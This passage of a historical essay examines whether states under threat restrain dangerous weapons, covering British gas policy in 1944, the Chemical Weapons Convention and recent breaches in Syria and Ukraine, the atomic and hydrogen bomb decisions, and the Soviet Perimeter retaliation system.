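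The chiefs replied on 26 July. Their report left out all moral considerations and concluded on military grounds that starting chemical warfare would be counterproductive, according to Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013). Their planners had also considered germ warfare, according to a 1974 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Churchill answered on 29 July that he was not convinced. He complained that he could not prevail against the clergy and the military at the same time, and asked to revisit the question if the situation got worse.

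A wartime Ministry of Information opinion report, held by MOI Digital, found that most of the public also seemed to oppose reprisals with gas or flying bombs, if only because these might divert aircraft from military targets. The report added that no one would object to even heavier bombing of German cities, so the opposition was to particular weapons and did not extend to protecting German civilians.

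This episode provides only limited evidence about acute threats, because Allied armies were already ashore in Normandy and the flying bombs, though they killed many civilians, did not threaten Britain with defeat. Churchill's first condition was therefore not met, and the chiefs did not accept that gas would meet the second. Their refusal still mattered, because Churchill wanted the option and had to ask officers who would judge it by its military results.

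Germany was under greater pressure to use gas than Britain. By early 1945 its leaders expected the destruction of their state, and they possessed nerve agents that the Allies did not have. They had no moral objection to gas, having murdered Jews with it in the extermination camps, but they did not use it against the Allied armies or British cities. Lewis attributes this entirely to mutual deterrence. Fear of retaliation is a convincing explanation for Germany, whose cities were exposed to Allied bombers, but it explains the British decision less well, since Churchill thought his side would come out ahead in an exchange of gas attacks.

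The British chiefs expected no gain from gas, and German leaders had good reason to think that using it would leave them worse off. Both sides had also kept protective equipment and large stocks of gas, so neither could repeat the surprise of 1915.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the breaches since

The most serious breach of the Geneva Protocol after 1945 came in the Iran-Iraq War. Iraq, a party to the Protocol, used mustard gas and nerve agents extensively from 1983, after Iranian forces had crossed into its territory. In March 1988 its chemical attack on the town of Halabja killed thousands of Kurdish civilians. Iraq had reason to fear defeat at times, and Iran could not retaliate on a comparable scale.

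The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, closed most of the gaps in the earlier rules. It bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it forbids use even in retaliation. States cannot attach reservations to its articles. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects the 193 member states.

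The Convention's definition is also much harder to evade than the 1899 declaration's. The declaration depended on how the gas was delivered, which allowed the argument that it didn't cover gas released from cylinders. The Convention covers any toxic chemical unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that suit that purpose. The Trench, a site on chemical and biological disarmament, traces this principle to a draft disarmament treaty of the early 1930s.

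In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, completing the destruction of all stockpiles that member states had declared. Restraint has returned in both law and practice, and it goes well beyond the promise of 1925, because a state returning to gas would first have to rebuild its arsenal. The destruction covered only declared stockpiles, however. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and the OPCW later found its government responsible for the deadly 2018 chemical attack on Douma, according to the UK government's *Use of Chemical Weapons in Douma, Syria* (2023).

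The latest findings, from Ukraine, mainly concern CS, a tear gas that police may use against riots but that the Convention prohibits as a method of warfare. The OPCW confirmed CS at the front in November 2024 and again in February 2025, in samples from the Dnipropetrovsk region (OPCW (2025)). It did not say who had used the gas, because Ukraine had not asked it to, as the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* explains.

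On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of a September 2024 incident in which, it says, a Russian drone dropped a tear gas grenade into a trench. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls it the first investigation to link CS, a type of tear gas, to the Russian military. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, of which 3,000 left soldiers needing medical care. On 19 November UNN (2026), a Ukrainian news agency, reported that investigators had named a Russian colonel as a suspect in ordering such attacks.

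On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*). Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Its envoy said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

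The evidence for these claims is uneven. OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed CS in the samples from the trench, and the OPCW considers Ukraine's methods sound. The attribution to Russia and the total of 14,000 come from Ukraine, which is a party to the war, but Western intelligence findings are consistent with its account. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, says those findings describe Russian troops using the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and shoot them in the open.

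In 2024 the United States had made the more serious accusation that Russia was also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The State Department attributed this to a desire for "tactical gains on the battlefield", in a statement quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war*. If that is right, Russia is breaking the ban without any acute threat to its survival, and for the same reason Falkenhayn tried gas in 1915, to move an enemy out of its trenches.

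## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1950

The physicists who built the atomic bomb began because Germany might get one first. They recorded far more fear about the long-term consequences of their work than Haber did, but mostly after that threat had passed. Germany had already surrendered by June 1945, when a group of them warned in detail of a nuclear arms race.

An atomic bomb works by fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a large enough piece of the right material, this chain reaction causes an enormous explosion in less than a millionth of a second. The material must be either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which forms in reactors.

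### Why the physicists began

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in London in 1933 and tried to keep it secret. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that he gave the British Admiralty a secret patent on it. In early 1939, after chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, Szilard asked other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. Enrico Fermi, in New York, disagreed but accepted a majority vote. The plan failed because it needed every capable group to join, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. Its articles of March and April showed that a chain reaction was feasible. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

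Szilard then turned to the American government. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* reproduces the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Einstein warned that one bomb carried in by boat might destroy a port and some of its surroundings. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and he asked for faster experiments and a supply of ore. He did not mention an arms race or any other danger beyond the coming war.

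In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated that about a pound of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, an estimate that was far too low. They foresaw that wind would carry radioactive material for miles and that the bomb would kill large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They had no evidence of a German project, but they saw no defence except the threat of a similar bomb. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so they thought it would be too late to start once Britain had proof that Germany had the weapon. They therefore recommended production even if Britain never intended to attack with the bomb.

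This argument requires only a real possibility of a German bomb and a very large loss if Britain had no reply, so it holds even if *q*, the probability that the rival will adopt, is not high.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, reasoned the same way. He told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that he first thought of a bomb in February 1939 and tried to push the idea out of his mind. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", quoted in the blog post *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he wrote that he came to see the bomb purely as a deterrent and never envisaged using it, even against Germany. He wrote this four decades later, but Frisch and Peierls had made the same argument in writing in 1940.

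None of these early documents predicted a nuclear arms race. Frisch and Peierls feared the effects of using the bomb, and Einstein feared that Germany would have it. The evidence that wartime threats overrode long-term caution is therefore weaker for the decision to start work on the bomb than for the decisions of 1945.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion, which would be hotter than anything before it on Earth, might start a reaction that burned the whole atmosphere.

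Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion. If a bomb started enough of these reactions, their energy might heat the next layer of air until it burned too. The burning spreads only if the hot air gains energy faster than it loses it. The nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the surrounding air.

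Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, though *Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, cautions that the wartime version may have differed. The three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were uncertain, for example by assuming that nitrogen reacts very readily. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that they still found that the energy lost to radiation always exceeded the energy gained. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have required completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of material, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms.

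The paper nevertheless recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, left two accounts of the risk he would accept. He recalled thinking in 1942 that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race, which ranked the larger danger above the acute threat. But in an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he said he would have stopped the work if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

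In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and it was far too large. But Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton considered a risk of this size roughly acceptable.

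About 2.3 billion people were alive, so Compton's threshold of three in a million amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. The threshold looks modest by that comparison, but the comparison leaves out future generations. Kent argues that even without counting them, the risk would have to be no more than about one in a million billion per year to be consistent with ordinary rules on radiation hazards.

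The scientists settled among themselves whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Ord objects that secrecy prevented outside review and that people who wanted the bomb for their country were judging its safety. He would have liked a second team to work independently and another to argue for stopping. He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which exploded with three times the predicted force because the designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Bravo team was making a best estimate and the atmosphere calculation assumed the worst throughout. Ord's case for independent review still holds, because the people checking the calculation could not know what kind of mistake they might have made.

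By the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945, the danger of setting the atmosphere on fire had become a joke. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Fermi offered bets on whether the test would destroy the world. This annoyed General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, but he later decided it had calmed people's nerves. The chemist James Conant briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

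### The false belief in a German bomb

Chemists had discovered fission in Berlin, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. Many scientists in the American programme thought Germany might be up to two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Germany had in fact dropped its military uranium project as useless for the current war and kept a small reactor programme. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), the government did so after Heisenberg concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible but would take many years. That account is sympathetic to Heisenberg and stresses his relief at avoiding a moral choice, but the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* also finds that by the end of 1942 the Germans considered a bomb unlikely to succeed.

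The table, which draws mainly on Ord, compares the two programmes.

| Period | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Starts a secret army project | Sets up a small committee after Einstein's letter |
| 1940 to 1941 | Physicists realise that plutonium could fuel a bomb | The committee makes little progress |
| 1942 | Drops the bomb project | Commits to a bomb, puts Groves in charge and starts the first reactor |
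| 1943 to 1945 | Never achieves a self-sustaining reactor | Spends most of the $1.8 billion that the last three years of the project cost |

The American programme cost only about $15 million in its first three years. Almost all the spending and work therefore came after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb.

Ord still thinks the fear was reasonable. Germany had started early, and it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could have afforded one. He adds that better information would not always have slowed the race, since German leaders would probably have expanded their own project if they had known in 1942 how much the Americans were about to invest. But ignorance also created danger. In 1943, American scientists who feared that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material began designing such a weapon themselves, and stopped only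 after deciding that such a German attack was unlikely.

Groves sent an intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, into Europe behind the advancing armies. At Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit as later observing that this discovery came eight months before the Trinity test. *Restricted Data* notes that by the spring of 1945 the mission had seen enough of Germany to be certain there was no German bomb.

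The German physicists interned in Britain did not at first believe the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that some American amateur was bluffing, according to transcripts quoted in Restricted Data. Einstein later said that he would "have never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Rotblat had moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay published by the Nuclear Museum, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because Soviet soldiers were dying by the thousand in the war against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also told him he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany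 had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once Germany's failure was clear.

Rotblat asked colleagues, both before he left the project and long afterwards, why they stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to work to control it afterwards. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

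Secrecy also kept people on the project. Security officers had a file accusing Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. They conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The Alsos findings also did not reach everyone who had joined because of Germany. In June 1945 scientists in Chicago wrote that they had feared a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe, more than five months after Goudsmit's discovery at Strasbourg had removed the basis for that fear.

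By 1945 Japan could not threaten the survival of the United States. The remaining reasons for the bomb were to shorten the war, as Haber had hoped to do with gas, and to strengthen the American position towards the Soviet Union. The timing of the Trinity test reflected the second aim, since President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked. Like the British bombing of German cities, the work continued after the emergency that had justified it was over. Rotblat was not sure he would act differently if a similar threat arose.

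### The warnings of 1945

James Franck, who had served in Haber's gas unit in the First World War, chaired a committee at the Chicago laboratory that examined the bomb's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome that lead and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

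The Franck Report opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan on two grounds. If international control was possible, the attack would destroy the trust that control required, because nobody would believe a country that had secretly built such a weapon, used it without warning and then proposed to ban it. If control was impossible, the attack would start an arms race sooner than necessary and leave the United States less time to extend its lead. The report preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. It also pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them, so the public could accept preparing a weapon solely for an extreme emergency.

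A panel that included Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and Fermi replied that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. Teller saw the long-term danger as a reason to use the bomb, telling Szilard that its use in combat might convince everyone that the next war would be fatal.

The first version of Szilard's petition, which had 59 signatures, asked the president not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. According to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard did not submit it. He weakened the demand to win more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), signed by Szilard and 69 others, asked Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed peace terms. The signatories wrote that they had once feared a nuclear attack on the United States, but that Germany's defeat had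 removed this danger. They warned that the country that first used the bomb might have to answer for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

The petition did not reach Truman before American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who describes the lists in a note to his transcription of the petition, infers that officials used them to retaliate against the signers. If he is right, the colleagues who had told Rotblat they feared for their careers had good reason to.

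On 10 August 1945 Truman ordered that nobody should drop a third bomb without his express permission. The military had expected to have one ready within about ten days. Truman's order was the first important safeguard on the bomb's use, and American presidents have kept the authority to approve its use ever since.

### The plans for international control

Before the bomb existed, Bohr had proposed telling the Soviet Union about the project and bringing it in as a partner to try to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill rejected the idea because he distrusted the Soviets. Ord notes that, in hindsight, the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies already had the secrets.

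In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, produced a detailed plan for control. Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. National governments would keep only safe activities, such as research with small reactors.

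Under this arrangement, any plant run by a country would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out whether national plants were secretly diverting material. The Authority would also spread its own plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have plants on theirs and about a year's warning.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher. On 14 June 1946 he demanded guaranteed punishment for violators and ruled out any use of the Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing weapons first, and setting up controls afterwards.

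Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners under Baruch's plan while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb, and Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before it knew whether the Soviet Union was building bombs. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations. In December a United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council blocked it.

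Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about powerful technologies. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), radical schemes for control can win broad support, though this support may be "tenuous and cynical". They also concluded that secrecy is likely to play an important role and may do harm. Baruch's additions made agreement harder, but they probably did not decide the outcome. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and even the original plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign officials before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

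### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 29 August 1949 ended the American monopoly and revived Teller's idea of a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to start the fusion of hydrogen nuclei. Such a weapon could be hundreds or thousands of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In 1945 Teller had assured Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the atmosphere and that its danger lay in human behaviour.

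In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it, though they thought there was a better than even chance of building the bomb within five years. They argued that it had no natural limit to its power and could hardly serve any purpose except destroying large populations. Building it would also use reactor capacity needed for ordinary atomic bombs.

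Six members of the committee wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that American atomic bombs, which numbered about 170 at the end of that year, would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", instead wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb would need testing and other countries could probably detect the test.

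The commission opposed the programme by three votes to two, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Teller and influential members of Congress supported it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the question for only a few minutes. He reportedly asked whether the Russians could do it, and when they said yes, he replied that there was no choice. That day he announced that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the "so-called hydrogen or superbomb", as quoted in *John Ward* (2020). Four days earlier Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, but the public learned of this only after the announcement.

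Truman's advisers feared falling behind but did not expect conquest within months. His decision therefore resembles the moderate-threat case in the earlier calculation, where a state adopts because it expects its rival to do so. That expectation was correct, since Soviet physicists were already working on the problem. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have regarded American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. This weakens the case for the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted, although the United States could have waited to see whether a test occurred. Neither this evidence nor Truman's question addressed the other six members' argument that the United States would be safe without the weapon even if the Soviet Union had it.

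The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

### What restraint exists now

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The United States did not use one in Korea or Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, although none of their enemies in these wars could retaliate with nuclear weapons of their own. Deterrence alone does not explain this restraint, and a strong reluctance to be the first to use the bomb again probably contributed. But none of these wars threatened the survival of the United States or the Soviet Union, so they do not show whether the restraint would hold under an acute threat.

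Treaties have limited the testing and spread of the bomb more successfully than its possession. Fallout from the Castle Bravo test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and strengthened public demands for a test ban. A 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea was the only country confirmed to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and the end of 2025.

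The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows only five states to have nuclear weapons and obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, now have them too, as does North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The total of nine is still far lower than many governments feared in the 1960s.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025, according to independent estimates. Russia and the United States hold nearly nine tenths of the current total. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, when each side had less reason to fear the other and arms control treaties let each verify the other's cuts.

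The last of these treaties, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles or assigned to bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not extend the limits and called for a new treaty instead. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the size of the two largest arsenals. Both countries could exceed the old limits without building new warheads, by loading stored ones onto existing missiles.

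## The Soviet Perimeter system for automatic nuclear retaliation

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if someone can still order its use afterwards. Perimeter was the Soviet Union's backup system for giving that order if an American strike killed the leadership. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Soviet engineers also designed a fully automatic version, in which no person would make the final decision. By most accounts from people involved, the military rejected that version as too dangerous and kept a human crew. Writers use the name "Dead Hand" for both versions, which causes much of the confusion about the system.

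### The fear of decapitation

Soviet leaders had feared a decapitating strike, an attack on the country's leadership, since Leonid Brezhnev's time, according to David Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on the research behind his book *The Dead Hand*. At a 1972 exercise, officers told Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. Brezhnev then had to press a button, and *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts that he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

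Soviet strategy made the problem worse. In the late 1960s the government considered launching its missiles on warning, before enemy warheads landed, but chose to retaliate after an attack instead. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough, and that American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Many missiles would so survive an attack, but they would be useless if nobody was left to order a launch.

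In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, thought their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. His department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. In 1981 the KGB had already made it part of its main objective to watch for preparations for a nuclear strike, according to History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*.

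Other officials were calmer. General Andrian Danilevich, who worked on strategy in the General Staff, remembered great tension there in 1983 but no "war scare". In *Cold War Interviews*, a collection of testimony given after the Cold War, he said that nobody on the staff expected an imminent American strike and that the KGB exaggerated military matters it did not understand. The evidence for an acute threat is therefore mixed. The Pershings arrived while Perimeter was still being tested, but they cannot explain why the project began, since engineers devised it in the 1970s.

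### From activation to launch

Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published a full description of Perimeter. The sequence below combines accounts by Podvig and Hoffman with *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited.

1. In peacetime, the launch system physically cannot carry out a launch order. In a crisis, the leaders can issue a "preliminary command" that connects it. This command does not order a launch, but it authorises a reserve command post to do so under certain conditions.
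2. Sensors must detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory, for example from seismic shocks, light or radiation.
3. Equipment must confirm that the post has lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff.
4. If both conditions hold, duty officers in a hardened underground bunker can launch the command rockets. Hoffman describes three officers inside a concrete globe.
5. The command rockets carry radio transmitters. They fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting launch orders and authorisation codes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews.

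The Soviet Union tested Perimeter's last step on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs the exercise from interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and the test seemed unremarkable. The test showed that the rockets could transmit a launch order, but not whether a person would have to give it.

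The United States had similar command rockets earlier, as Danilevich pointed out. To address the same danger, it also authorized some military commanders to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair dates these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s.

### The rejected automatic version

Under the original plan, leaders could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If they did not then send a stop order within a set time, the command rockets would launch automatically. The plan would guarantee retaliation if the leaders were killed, and surviving leaders could cancel it if the alarm proved false. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the Soviet Union dropped the plan partly because the stop order might fail, leaving nobody able to halt the launch.

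*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarises a first-hand account that Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave in 1993. Surikov said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, and that the head of his institute and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Danilevich also said the idea was rejected, because automation could cause an accidental nuclear war.

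Surikov said that Korobushin had stopped the automatic trigger, but Korobushin had given a different account. In December 1992, nine months before Surikov's interview, he said that a system was in place that would launch all remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every leader and command centre. Sensors would trigger the command rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button", although the system would be switched on only in a crisis. His statement is hard to dismiss because he had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces.

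The best written evidence from the time supports Surikov's account. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 internal document in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if the military had already built such a system, but the passage does not explain why the proposal had made no progress. The evidence that fear of an accident decided the matter comes mainly from interviews several years later, and Burr and Savranskaya warn that time and selective memory can distort such testimony.

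Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the command system never operated in automatic mode, but says outsiders don't know how much freedom the crew in the reserve post would have. Hoffman writes that the fate of the Earth would be in the hands of the three officers. Blair gives the crew a much smaller role, reporting that a small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. According to the Roanoke Times (1993), some American intelligence analysts doubted Blair's account and considered such a system unlikely but possible.

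Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of automation. Podvig argues that Blair did this, since a missile that launches without its local crew still launches on an order that someone gave. Few dispute that the final steps are automatic. The open questions are whether a person must act before the command rockets launch, and whether that person may refuse. If the officers only follow a checklist, they are formally in the loop but offer little protection against a faulty sensor.

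Although the Soviet government feared decapitation, Danilevich said it turned down an automatic trigger because it could nearly guarantee retaliation in other ways. Mobile missiles and submarines were hard to destroy, several command centres could send the launch order, and a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. An automatic trigger would therefore have added little deterrence while creating a new way to start a war by accident. Such a war could have come at any moment and killed the leaders making the decision. They had much less reason to discount that danger than one that would fall on their successors, so their refusal is weaker evidence that leaders under threat will respect long-term dangers.

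### Whether the system reduces the pressure to launch early

Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, defended it as protection against false alarms. He told the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) that its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake". Leaders who receive an ambiguous warning may feel they must launch at once or lose the chance. With Perimeter, they could activate the system and wait, then switch it off if the radar had picked up a flock of geese.

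Podvig extends this argument to the whole Soviet command system. In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), he cites Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet military industry, who said that the order to retaliate could come only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders therefore did not have to make an irreversible decision on a warning alone. Podvig infers that the false alarm of September 1983, when Soviet satellites wrongly reported several American missile launches, was less dangerous than people usually believe. Perimeter was not yet on combat duty, so this reassurance about the 1983 alarm rests on the rule of waiting for explosions.

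Other insiders contradict that rule. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that his main objective had been a system able to launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders preferred to strike first in a crisis because they doubted that their missiles and communications could survive an attack. Perimeter could ease the fear that nobody would be left to give the order, but it could not protect the missiles, so leaders who doubted their missiles could survive would still have felt pressure to launch early.

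Yarynich's argument also supports more automation than the Soviet Union accepted. Leaders could be more confident of retaliation from a machine than from three frightened officers, who might refuse. By keeping the crew, the Soviet Union gave up some of that confidence in return for protection against accidents. Blair thought the remaining risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, which is when leaders would activate the system.

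The best-known objection to Perimeter comes from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), whose title character points out that a doomsday machine is useless if nobody knows about it. Slate applied the point to the Soviet system, which could not deter an enemy that had never heard of it. Belyakov had also seen this problem and proposed notifying the adversary, but the Soviet government never publicly explained how its command system guarded against decapitation. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

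The objection is sound about deterrence, but it does not affect Yarynich's argument, because Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders whether or not Americans knew about it. Secrecy was also dangerous, since American planners might have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. Blair and Yarynich both wanted governments to discuss the system openly.

### Whether Perimeter is still in service

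Perimeter probably still exists, but its current condition and settings are unknown. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News it was still in place at a lower level of alert. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, later said it was functioning and had been improved, although Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* notes that he did not explain what he meant by either word. In November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", according to The Moscow Times (2020). None of these statements shows whether a crew must still approve a launch.

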